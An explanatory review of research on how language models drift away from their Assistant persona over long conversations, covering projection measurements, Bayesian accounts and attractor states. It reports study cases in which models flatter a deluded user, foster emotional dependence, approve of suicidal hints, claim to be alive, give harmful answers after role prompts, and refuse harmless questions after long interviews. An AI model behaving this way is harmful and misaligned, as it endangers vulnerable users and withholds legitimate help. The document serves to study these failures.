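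The most informative test would change the task without giving new evidence about the speaker. Suppose that, after a long run of reckless replies, the user writes that the exercise is over and asks a real question about their own savings. If the model was playing along, it should become cautious at once, whether it had given 10 reckless replies or 200. If it had inferred that the speaker was reckless, it should keep giving reckless advice, because the user could have sent that message to a reckless or a cautious speaker. In that case, recovery should also be harder after more reckless replies.

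The nearest existing experiments fall short of this. Liu and colleagues found that a system message telling Gemini to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 53.3% to zero in one financial test. But such a message also implies that the text was never the assistant's own, so both explanations predict recovery. The request to step out of character in *Personascope* has a similar problem, because it asks the model to speak as the language model it really is, which amounts to telling it to be the Assistant.

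A better experiment would use replies the model had written itself, with no instruction to continue them. It would also need matching conversations in which the user never announced a change of task, because *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that characters assigned at the start tend to revert to the default assistant anyway. In the invented restaurant chat, the user has been enjoying the encouragement, and a model could reasonably infer that he wants it. The test would come if he then wrote, "Seriously now, can I afford this loan?" A model that was only playing along would probably give him the figures and the risks, while one that had taken on the persona of a loyal friend would probably tell him to take the loan.

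## Drift in ordinary conversations, measured turn by turn

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the earlier assistant replies themselves. Lu and colleagues let models write their own replies in simulated conversations and measured how close each one was to the Assistant persona. Some kinds of conversation moved the models far from that persona without any jailbreak. But how close each reply was depended heavily on the user's latest message, which is hard to reconcile with a persona that changes gradually as evidence accumulates.

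### The conversations and the measurement

The researchers tested the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they had used to find the Assistant Axis. The conversations were about coding, writing, the kind of personal problems people take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users, such as a computer science student at Berkeley and a graduate student struggling with perfectionism. The language model Kimi K2 then wrote 20 topics for each user, making 100 conversations per subject.

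Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the users in separate runs, so that one model's habits would not determine the result. Conversations lasted up to 15 turns, and the tested models had no system prompt. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

The measurement was a projection, a single number for how far a model's activations extend along a chosen direction:

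projection = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

Here h is the list of activations at a middle layer, averaged over all the tokens in one reply, v is the Assistant Axis, and d is the number of entries in each list. A higher projection means a more Assistant-like reply. The projection measures only differences along the axis, so two very different replies can have the same value.

For each turn, Lu and colleagues averaged the projections across all conversations that lasted that long, and left out turns that fewer than ten conversations reached. As in the many-shot experiments, smooth averages can hide abrupt changes in individual cases.

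All three models stayed near the Assistant in coding conversations and in most writing conversations. They moved much further away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations and least in writing.

What users wanted from the model seems to have mattered more than their emotions. In one coding topic, the student was anxious because a partner was counting on them, yet coding conversations in general stayed near the Assistant. The researchers also grouped user messages by meaning. Replies were most Assistant-like after requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. They were least Assistant-like after users revealed emotional vulnerability, asked for a specific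 authorial voice, or pressed the model to reflect on itself or describe its experiences.

### Why the regression is a problem for simple accumulation

Lu and colleagues next tested how well they could use a user's message to predict the following reply's position on the axis and its change from the previous reply. They turned about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then made the predictions using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that works well with many variables. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

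R² was between 0.53 and 0.77 for position, depending on the model, but only 0.10 for the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message, not on its earlier position.

Simple accumulation predicts roughly the opposite. If each turn adds evidence to a running total, the latest message should predict the latest change well, while the total should depend on the whole conversation. After ten unrelated messages of similar weight, the last would account for only a tenth of the variation in position.

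However, messages in a real conversation are related. The table compares the measured values with four invented cases. In the first two, position depends only on the latest message and random variation. In the other two, it is a running total after ten messages.

| What sets the position | R² for position | R² for change |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message, with unrelated messages | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Latest message, with similar successive messages | 0.65 | 0.12 |
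| Running total, with unrelated messages | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Running total, with the same kind of message throughout and much random variation | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.10 |

The second case assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the effects of one message and the next, and it matches the measurements well. The third is clearly wrong. The fourth comes close because, when every message in a conversation is of the same kind, the latest one can be used to predict the others. However, it only reaches the bottom of the measured range, and including turns before the tenth would lower its R² for position. The regression therefore supports the latest message over a running total, but it does not rule out accumulation.

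Lu and colleagues also note that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. One of their simulated users complained that the model was "still hedging", which makes sense only if it had hedged before. A user who receives a warm reply may also reveal more in the next message. If the history shapes the message and the message then shifts the model's persona, the regression attributes the whole effect to the message.

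This could also explain why the averages in therapy-like and philosophical conversations tended to fall over time. If the latest message alone mattered, the messages must have become more personal or more insistent as the conversations went on, which is plausible because the simulated users were responding to the model.

In-context inference could also still be correct in a modified form. Bigelow and colleagues' formula assumes that the speaker stays the same throughout the context, so old evidence counts as much as new. But speakers change in many documents, as when a novel moves from one scene to the next. A model that accounted for this would give recent text more weight. It would then leave the Assistant persona, and return to it, sooner than a running total of the evidence predicts.

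In one case study, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, which moved it far from the Assistant. Its projection fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After enough of these explanations, Qwen was back in the Assistant's usual range. It then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. But the requests were different, so the passport question may have been easier to refuse.

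### The same last message after different histories

Researchers could separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history by ending different conversations with the same message. For example, a user might ask, "Can I afford this loan?" after ten turns of help with a spreadsheet, after ten turns of increasingly intimate conversation, or at the start of a new chat. Every version would need to include the same figures for income and debt, because different financial information could justify different answers. To control for length, a fourth version would put meaningless text as long as the ten-turn histories before the question.

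If only the latest message matters, all four replies should have about the same projection and give equally careful advice. If evidence accumulates, the intimate conversation should produce the least Assistant-like reply, and 20 turns of it should have more effect than 10. If recent evidence matters more, putting the intimate turns first and the spreadsheet last should remove much of the effect.

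Several experiments come close to this design, although none measured position on the Assistant Axis. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B the same yes-or-no questions with and without a scripted conversation before them. In one script, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% with no conversation to zero after this script. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 63.3% on questions about its own identity, such as whether it was a large language model, but only from 99% to 95% on basic science questions.

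The conversation history affected the answers, and the small fall in accuracy on science questions suggests that length was not the main cause. The fall on identity questions suggests that the model had taken on some of the character as well as the opinions. After a separate conversation about AI consciousness, accuracy on the identity questions fell much less, to 86.7%.

However, the shifts in the model's activations were reversible rather than cumulative. Lampinen and colleagues identified a direction in the activations that distinguished true answers from false ones, then gave Gemma a script in which two language models argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the answers that registered as true along this direction switched back and forth as Gemma played each side. The role Gemma was playing at the time seems to have determined the result, although the script made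 each change of role obvious, which an ordinary chat rarely does.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of behaviour. A researcher had played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot adopted a name and claimed to be conscious. The team gave five models the same 12 messages after none, 50 or all 116 of these turns. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3.

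GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became significantly riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase fell just short of statistical significance. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became significantly safer. They sometimes acknowledged mistakes in earlier replies and used the established relationship to encourage the user to seek help.

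This is strong evidence that a model's response depends on more than the latest message. It also shows that the same history can move models in opposite directions, because the history is evidence about the user as well as about the character the model is playing. A message about a menacing reflection in a mirror might be the start of a ghost story if it came with no history, but after 116 turns it looks much more like a symptom. A model still playing the Assistant should then become more careful, while one that has taken on the other character is likely to continue the story.

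*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, criticises the experiment for testing only five models and for using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies. The second criticism matters less for comparing histories, because every model received the same finished transcript. All the results depend on one conversation, which is a greater weakness. The researchers also collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message, and the raters knew how much history came before each reply.

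In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They replayed excerpts of up to 20 messages to newer models and scored each model's reply to every user message. They repeated the test with more of the original conversation before the excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

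The researchers also estimated the effect of history while controlling for how often the assistant's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and that of relationship-related behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, by about 6. They found no clear effect on flattery or on actively facilitating harm. The model was therefore doing more than copying its earlier behaviour. The remaining effect could come from what the users wrote or from the length of the conversation, because the extra messages always added both.

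In one response that drew on such a history, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. It had treated a conversation with a vulnerable person as fiction, misjudging both the task and the speaker.

Conversation history has a similar effect when users try to obtain harmful answers. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), when the simulated user's messages became safer, the models' replies did not become safer to the same degree, although a message that looked safe could still pursue a harmful aim. Most of these studies do not control for conversation length. *ContextEcho* (2026) does, by comparing the same models after a real coding session and after filler text.

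Together, these studies show that conversation history can change a model's reply even when the last message stays the same, but not that every earlier turn counts equally. Most of the results would fit a model that relied mainly on the last 20 messages and less on older ones.

### From drift to harmful answers

A reply can be less Assistant-like without being harmful. A user may want a poem in the voice of a ghost, for example. Lu and colleagues therefore tested whether position on the axis predicts harm. In the first turn, they told a model to play one of 275 roles and asked it one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions. They paired each of the 2,750 possible first turns with all 440 harmful questions, so this too was a same-message test, though with a very short history.

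The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers in the second turn. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so the first reply's position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. The model very rarely gave a harmful answer after a first reply near the Assistant end.

Other factors, including the role itself, must account for most of the remaining variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often, so the moral difference between them must lie mostly in directions the projection doesn't measure. Leaving the Assistant persona therefore makes harmful answers possible, and their likelihood depends on the new character.

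The experiment is limited evidence about long conversations because the roles were explicit and the harmful question came immediately after them. A model that drifts over 15 turns might reach the same position on the axis without taking on any of these characters.

In one case study of a longer conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. The model was cautious at first, but as the user kept rejecting its cautious answers, its projection fell and it began to praise the user as a pioneer. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen dismissed the concern.

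Two other conversations involved emotional dependence. Qwen presented itself as the only companion a traumatised user needed, supported the user's withdrawal from other people, and missed a possible reference to suicide. Llama first described itself as an assistant but later acted as the user's romantic partner. When the user hinted at suicidal thoughts, Llama responded with approval. In both conversations, the projection fell as the replies got worse.

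The researchers replayed the same user messages while preventing the activations from falling below a set level on the axis, and the models responded more cautiously. This suggests that the change in activations contributed to the harmful replies. However, the researchers designed these conversations to bring out concerning behaviour, so the results do not show how often it happens.

### Simulated users and a single direction

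The main conversations were also less ordinary than their subjects suggest. Lu and colleagues told the simulated users that the purpose of the exercise was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. They also told them to keep most messages to two sentences at most, avoid politeness and mainly give directives. Real people sometimes write like this, but someone in distress may ramble, apologise or change the subject. The researchers acknowledge that a study with human users would be a better test.

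None of the three tested models was at the frontier even when the experiment took place, and all three answered without extended reasoning. The contrasting results for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 in the simulation experiment show that generalising from one group of models to another is risky. But Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a much more recent model, became more likely to show delusion-related behaviour and less likely to discourage violence as the conversation grew.

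A single direction may not show which parts of a persona have changed. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the Assistant in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, into separate features, some related to being an AI and others to habits such as offering help or comforting the user. Many of these features remained active when the model played a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. The feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four characters. A fall in the projection could therefore mean that the model has added a theatrical manner while keeping many of the Assistant's habits.

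Danilov and colleagues also found features that were active when the model was immersed in a role or a story, but rarely when it answered as the Assistant. Strong emotion could activate them without any request for role-play. One feature was active in 4.3% of the Assistant samples overall, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. In some of these replies, the model used stage directions or other theatrical language.

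The meaning of a direction may also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects on a model's answers at different points. They studied truth, not the Assistant Axis, but the axis may have the same problem because Lu and colleagues defined it from answers to single questions. A low projection at turn 15 may not mean quite the same thing as a low projection in those answers, so researchers need to check it against what the model writes.

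The speed of drift also varies between models. When Danilov and colleagues tested emotional conversations over several turns, Gemma entered the immersed state at once, whereas Llama 3.1 8B moved into it gradually. Llama's gradual change is what we would expect if drift comes from accumulated context, while Gemma's immediate switch fits a strong response to the latest message, so each explanation may be right for different models.

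## When the model's own replies become evidence

A model that infers its persona from the context infers it partly from its own earlier replies, which are part of the context for the next one. In the restaurant chat, the joke made the loyal friend persona more probable, which in turn made a half-hearted warning about risk more probable. That warning then became further evidence for the same persona.

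Under Bayes' rule, this loop by itself, with nothing added by the user, does not on average move a model away from the Assistant.

### Why an ideal sampler gains nothing on average

Suppose a model gives the loyal friend a probability of 0.2 and the Assistant 0.8. The user asks whether to invest in the restaurant. The friend would say yes with a probability of 0.9 and the Assistant with a probability of 0.1. An ideal sampler chooses its answer at random, using exactly the probabilities it predicts:

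P(yes) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

P(no) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

It then reads its answer and updates its belief in the friend:

belief after yes = 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.26 = 0.69

belief after no = 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.74 = 0.03

average belief = 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03 = 0.2

The large rise after an unlikely yes exactly offsets the small fall after a likely no. The same holds for any number of possible replies. If r is a reply and c is the persona, adding up over all the replies gives:

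Σ P(r) × P(c | r) = Σ P(c) × P(r | c) = P(c)

This is an average over many chats. In a single chat, even an ideal sampler settles on one persona if the questions continue for long enough, because the probability it assigns to the friend approaches either 0 or 1. The average has to stay at 0.2, so the sampler settles on the friend in 20% of chats and the Assistant in 80%. If the starting odds were a thousand to one against the friend, about a thousand chats in a million would still end up with the friend, even though no user encouraged it.

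### When the likelier reply always wins

Operators can make a model's choice of words less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it predicts. Lower temperatures favour the more likely options, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Unlikely replies then come up too rarely to balance the others, or never come up at all.

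The table shows the average belief in the friend after one answer to the restaurant question, treating each answer as a single choice.

| Belief before answering | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The persona that starts out more probable gains probability with each answer. At a temperature of zero, a model that starts with a probability of 0.6 for the friend outputs yes every time, and that probability rises to 0.93, then 0.99, then 0.999. A model that starts at 0.2 outputs no every time, and the probability falls below 0.001 after three answers. Neither shift requires pressure from the user. Real models choose word by word, so the numbers would differ, but the direction should be the same.

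This partly helps safety. The Assistant normally starts well ahead, so at low temperatures its own replies reinforce it. Something else, such as the user's messages, has to push the other persona past the tipping point (0.5 in this example), after which the model's replies keep it there. A small push near the tipping point could therefore have a lasting effect. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (ICML 2026) argues more generally that many safety failures come from how a dialogue's history develops, rather than from any single prompt.

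G. and Lindsey observed something similar in word choice. They had the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B continue passages of web text and measured its uncertainty about each next word. At a temperature of 1, the uncertainty stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures it fell as the model wrote, and at a high temperature it rose. The loop would produce this pattern, but the result concerns words rather than personas, and repetitive text is also easier to predict.

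Post-trained models grow more certain even without a low temperature. When the researchers added a word exactly as surprising as the model expected, the model's uncertainty about the following word fell if the text was in chat format and hardly changed otherwise. An ideal sampler would also tend to become more certain as its belief settled, so this result does not show a bias towards the leading persona.

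A further test suggests that post-training has already removed much of the randomness. The researchers gave Llama open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each at a temperature of 1. The post-trained model repeated its most common topic much more often than the pretrained model did. If its manner varies as little as its topics, sampling at a temperature of 1 would not make it behave like the ideal sampler.

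### Do real models pass the averaging test?

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that language models violate the martingale property, the requirement that beliefs average out. They explain the property with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and asks a model to make up the other 50 before judging the drug. The invented patients contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's forecast. If they do, the model has changed its forecast by reading its own output. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

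The researchers tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on simple data. In the main test, a model saw 50 results from a biased coin and generated more, reading each new result before producing the next. They repeated this many times and checked whether the averages stayed within the range expected of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

Most models stayed within the range with 25 new results, though GPT-4 often did not, and more models went outside it with 100. The models did worse on other data. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when continuing a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

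These failures are strong evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but weaker evidence against approximate inference. Falck and colleagues point out that even rare errors accumulate when a model keeps reading its own output. With a 1% chance of an error at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They tried to account for this by discarding outliers and keeping most runs short.

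The result is still a reason for caution about long chats, because a model's forecasts can shift as it reads its own text, whatever the cause. On the coin test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model, which had no chat training. Falck and colleagues suggest that chat training may be the reason.

The coin test cannot show which persona would benefit. It also works only if the order of the results doesn't matter, which is true of coin tosses but not of conversations. To test personas, researchers would have a model continue the same chat hundreds of times, with neutral messages from the user, and check whether its average belief in each persona stayed where it began. They could estimate that belief with the internal measure that Yan and colleagues developed for Llama.

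### Claude talking to Claude

When two copies of a model talk to each other, almost all the text in the context is the model's own. Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in such conversations in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's testing and safety. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and then stay in.

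*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the finding that in more than 90% of the conversations, the two copies moved from philosophical exploration to gratitude, and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post about the finding, puts the share at nearly 100%. Its sample transcript ends with the copies exchanging folded-hands emoji and stage directions about silence and stillness.

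According to the system card, when Anthropic let Claude end its conversations with itself, Claude did so at turn 7 on average. This gives some idea of the time scale, but it doesn't measure how quickly the blissful state appeared, because a conversation could end before Claude reached that state or some time after.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer says the two copies converge through "some sort of feedback loop". In one version of this explanation, which Ko and Geiping cite, each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did, and the small increases add up.

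The averaging argument limits what we can infer from the 90% figure. Two ideal samplers could reach the same state in 90% of conversations only if that outcome had a probability of 90% from the start. Claude may already have been very likely to turn to spiritual subjects when it had no task and an agreeable partner. To show amplification, researchers would need to estimate the initial probability and find that it was much lower than 90%.

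The set-up also differs from a model rereading its own replies, because each copy receives the other's messages as if they came from a user. A copy that thanks its partner provides evidence about its own character and also encourages the partner to respond in kind.

### Attractors in debates between models

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in a less unusual setting. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as free college tuition, for 20 turns, with one model supporting the proposal and the other opposing it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The study compared seven main models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The researchers turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result mostly reflected the manner of the reply.

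Debates between copies of the same model moved towards a region typical of that model. The regions were similar when the researchers repeated some debates, or replaced the two sides with neutral discussants. They also differed in style:

- Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself much more than the other models did.
- Grok remained combative, with the most rebuttals and the least agreement.
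- Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, was both forceful and agreeable.

None of these is a single end state like Claude's silence. By the last turn, replies varied less between topics than at the start for three models and more for the other five, including a larger Claude model that the researchers ran for only ten turns. When the neutral discussants rated their own opinions after each turn, each model's ratings settled at their own level instead of growing more and more extreme. A loop that always strengthened the leading tendency should have made them more extreme.

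The evidence that the regions are separate is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping's main score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance always includes that spread, so the score cannot fall below 1. In a more informative test, the final replies did cluster by model, but only weakly (0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1).

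The study is better evidence of where debates end than of how fast they get there. The models' paths separated over the 20 turns, but six of the eight models had exactly the same spread at the first turn. This suggests that the paths began with the shared opening statement. If so, some of the early separation is just ordinary differences in style between models.

When different models debated each other, their final replies were usually closer together than when each had debated itself, with the gap shrinking by 24% on average. Claude Haiku moved least, about a quarter of the way towards its partner's usual region, and its partners began to comment more on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, about two-thirds of the way, but in only one pairing. A model's manner therefore depends on the other speaker's text as well as its own. In a chat with a person, a user who keeps a steady tone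 might limit how far the model's own replies shift its manner.

### Recognising a reply the Assistant would not have written

A model that rereads an out-of-character reply could treat it as evidence of a new persona, or as a mistake to correct. To correct it, the model would need to detect that the Assistant was unlikely to have written it.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B can recognize its own writing. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, from a librarian to a dragon. It then read the summaries, either as the Assistant or in character, and answered whether it had written them. The same weights had produced every summary, so only the persona differed.

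As the Assistant, the model claimed to have written its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, the librarian's with a probability of 0.89, and the pirate's with a probability of only 0.05. It could therefore detect an obvious change of character but not a subtle one. A model that gradually became a slightly more indulgent adviser might fail to detect the change in its earlier replies, although news summaries are a poor test of how indulgent a writer is.

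When the model played a distinctive character, such as the pirate or Shakespeare, it tended to claim a text as its own if the text was easier to predict in character than as the Assistant. Comparing the character with the text's actual writer accounted for these claims much less well. G. also tried other characters in place of the Assistant in this comparison, and the Assistant was among the best three of 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

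This comparison resembles the weight of evidence in Bayes' rule. G. suggests that the model does this kind of calculation, but calls the idea speculative. If it is right, a model that has taken on another persona can still work out what the Assistant would have written, so it still has the information it needs to return to the Assistant persona.

Another of G.'s experiments comes closer to showing the loop. Llama played a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and answered a question about looking at the stars in each role. G. then fed each answer back to it with a system prompt that described a helpful assistant instead. Over the first 20 tokens, the text was two to three times as surprising to the model as it was under the original role. By token 80, the gap had narrowed considerably.

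A few sentences would be enough to produce this result if the model's estimate of who was speaking were shifting from the Assistant to the pirate. But the model could also become more likely to use a pirate's vocabulary without that estimate changing. To tell these apart, G. could have asked a question on a serious subject after the pirate's answer and checked whether the next reply was less cautious.

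### What happens when the first reply is in character

If a model's replies reinforce whichever persona is already most likely, changing the first reply should change the ones that follow. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partially tests this with a training method that adjusts a model's weights so that it no longer adopts an unwanted persona when told to. For each question, the method moves the model's activations away from those of the unwanted persona, such as a flatterer, and towards those of a desirable counterpart, such as an honest adviser.

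The researchers then tested whether a longer conversation would bring the persona back in Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, the system prompt told the model to flatter the user, who planned to take out a variable-rate mortgage on a friend's advice. Four scripted follow-up messages were about the same decision, and the model's own replies stayed in the context. A score of 100 meant no sign of the unwanted persona.

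The score for flattery fell from 99.5 on the first turn to 95.0 on the fifth. The score for a persona that invents facts dropped to 86.5 on the second and third turns but recovered to 92.0. The scores for impolite, apathetic and evil personas never fell below 98. When another model instead rewrote the text around each question to try to revive the persona, the score for flattery fell to 75.5. That figure counts only the worst of five attempts, so it exaggerates the difference.

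The loop can explain why the personas did not return. The model's first reply was usually honest, and that reply then served as evidence that the speaker was honest, even though the system prompt still contained instructions to flatter. But a model that had lost the ability to flatter would produce the same result without the loop.

Li and colleagues asked for a second version of each fifth question, worded so that it could open a new chat with the same facts. These versions allow a better test of whether the model's own replies matter. If they do, its answer should be less flattering after four honest replies than in a new chat. The turn-by-turn scores cannot show this because they all come from conversations that kept the history. The comparison would be most useful on the original model, which flatters readily when told to. If its fifth answer were more flattering after four flattering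 replies than in a new chat, the history would be responsible. Replacing only the model's replies with neutral ones would then show how much of the effect came from its own words.

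## Very long sessions: which way models drift, and how soon

Most of the conversations described so far ran for 20 turns or fewer, but a user who works with a chatbot all day can build up hundreds of exchanges. If evidence accumulates over a whole conversation, these long sessions should change the persona most, and their content should determine the direction of the change. Two large studies let us test this. One gave models a character to play and followed them for about 100 rounds. The other questioned models at points in real working sessions that ran to thousands of messages.

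### Assigned characters over 100 rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used the system prompt to assign eight fictional characters to seven models, ranging from open ones with 4 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The characters included the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the boastful hunter Gaston and HAL 9000, a computer that tries to kill its crew. In the same prompt, the researchers instructed the model to stay in character and not reveal that it was an AI. As a baseline, they also tested the models with no assigned character.

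Each model had two kinds of conversation. The character-centred kind was an interview of 102 questions and remarks, such as a request to describe a childhood memory. The task-oriented kind used 102 messages that real users had sent to chatbots, including requests for a shortbread recipe and a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The models wrote all their own replies, but the messages they received were fixed in advance, so no user was pushing them in either direction.

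The researchers wanted to ask each model hundreds of test questions after different numbers of rounds. Generating a new conversation for every question would have been impractical, so they reused existing ones. They cut each finished conversation at ten points about 11 rounds apart, from an empty history to the full 102 rounds, and placed each of these openings, or prefixes, before every test question. They never added the answers to the conversation, so they could use the same conversation for all the tests.

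In task-oriented conversations, the replies were measurably less in character by round 7 and never recovered, while in character-centred ones the decline became clear only in the final rounds. As the characters faded, the models drifted towards the baseline rather than becoming erratic. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards the baseline's, and the wording of their answers to test questions also became more like the baseline's. After the full conversation, 41% fewer distinctive patterns separated the two sets of answers than with no history.

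The safety test used 450 questions, some unsafe and others that only sounded unsafe, such as how to kill a Python script. With no history, models playing a character refused unsafe questions less often than the baseline did. As the conversations grew longer, refusals rose towards the baseline level in both kinds of conversation. For example, with no history, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered a question about killing someone painfully, but it refused after 102 rounds.

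### Length does not always make a model less safe

These refusals became more common as the conversations grew longer, the opposite of what should happen if length alone eroded safety. The longest conversations reached between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model.

In-context inference can explain the direction of drift. The system prompt is strong evidence for Lestat, but post-training has given the model a prior that favours the Assistant. Even with a few vampire jokes, a shortbread recipe is much like what the Assistant would write, so every completed task adds a little evidence for the Assistant. The therapy-like conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated began with the Assistant but contained text that fitted other characters better, so the same process would move the model away from the Assistant.

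The two kinds of conversation also had different effects after the same number of rounds, and the differences remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with equal numbers of tokens, so content must have mattered. A fading system prompt could also explain the general direction of the drift, because the instruction to be a vampire was in that prompt. The researchers similarly suggest that the growing context dilutes the description of the character.

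### Characters that faded even in interviews

The interviews are harder for this account to explain, because the character faded when it should have become more firmly established. By the final rounds, the context contained about 100 replies in which Lestat had talked about himself, most of them in character, and each should have been evidence for Lestat. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, at which a model's own replies should reinforce whichever persona is already ahead.

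The quality of answers about the character's own background and expertise fell in both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them. It had dropped below its starting level by the first later test, after about 11 rounds, and was still below it at every test after that. One possible explanation is that the interview questions were too generic. Questions about handling stress in the workplace or balancing personal and professional life could prompt assistant-like answers even from a model playing a vampire. To support this explanation, the researchers would need to show that assistant-like passages appeared in the replies before the character began to fade. Otherwise, the late fading looks more like an effect of the conversation's length or the weakening of an early instruction.

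The rise in refusals also does not closely match the fading of the character. In longer conversations, models refused unsafe questions more often after interviews than after tasks, and sometimes more often than the baseline. If refusals rose because the character was giving way to the Assistant, they should have risen most in task-oriented conversations, where the character faded faster.

After interviews, models also refused more of the harmless questions. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds. Models that had only returned to their default should have been as willing to help as the baseline. Perhaps a long interview with a villain makes a question about killing look more serious. The history would then be evidence about the user's purpose as well as about the speaker. The study did not test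 this.

Length or frequent changes of subject probably made answers worse too. In the later rounds of task-oriented conversations, answers to general instructions got worse even for models without a character. This is the least reliable measurement, because the model that judged the answers agreed with a human rater only slightly more often than chance, compared with 98% of the time on refusals. Larger models kept to their characters better, but every model changed over the conversation.

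### Identity questions in real working sessions

*ContextEcho* began with models that had no assigned character. The first version, from May 2026, tested 23 models from ten organisations, mainly on one session of 9,643 messages. A later version raised the total to 57 sessions, donated by 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, tools in which a model writes and runs code. A few sessions involved writing or other document work. The researchers ran all 57 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and an open model, Qwen3-32B, and smaller samples on several other models.

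At a chosen point in a session, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question about the model itself to the copy. They recorded the answer and discarded the copy. This let them test the same session at many points without the question influencing later measurements.

There were 25 questions, and the main results used the five about coding, such as which programming language the model liked best and whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs. Another model scored the answers from 0, for a personal claim made without reservation, to 3, for a fully assistant-like answer. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after filler text of the same length:

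drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically said it had no favourite programming language, but late in the real session it chose Python and praised its instant feedback.

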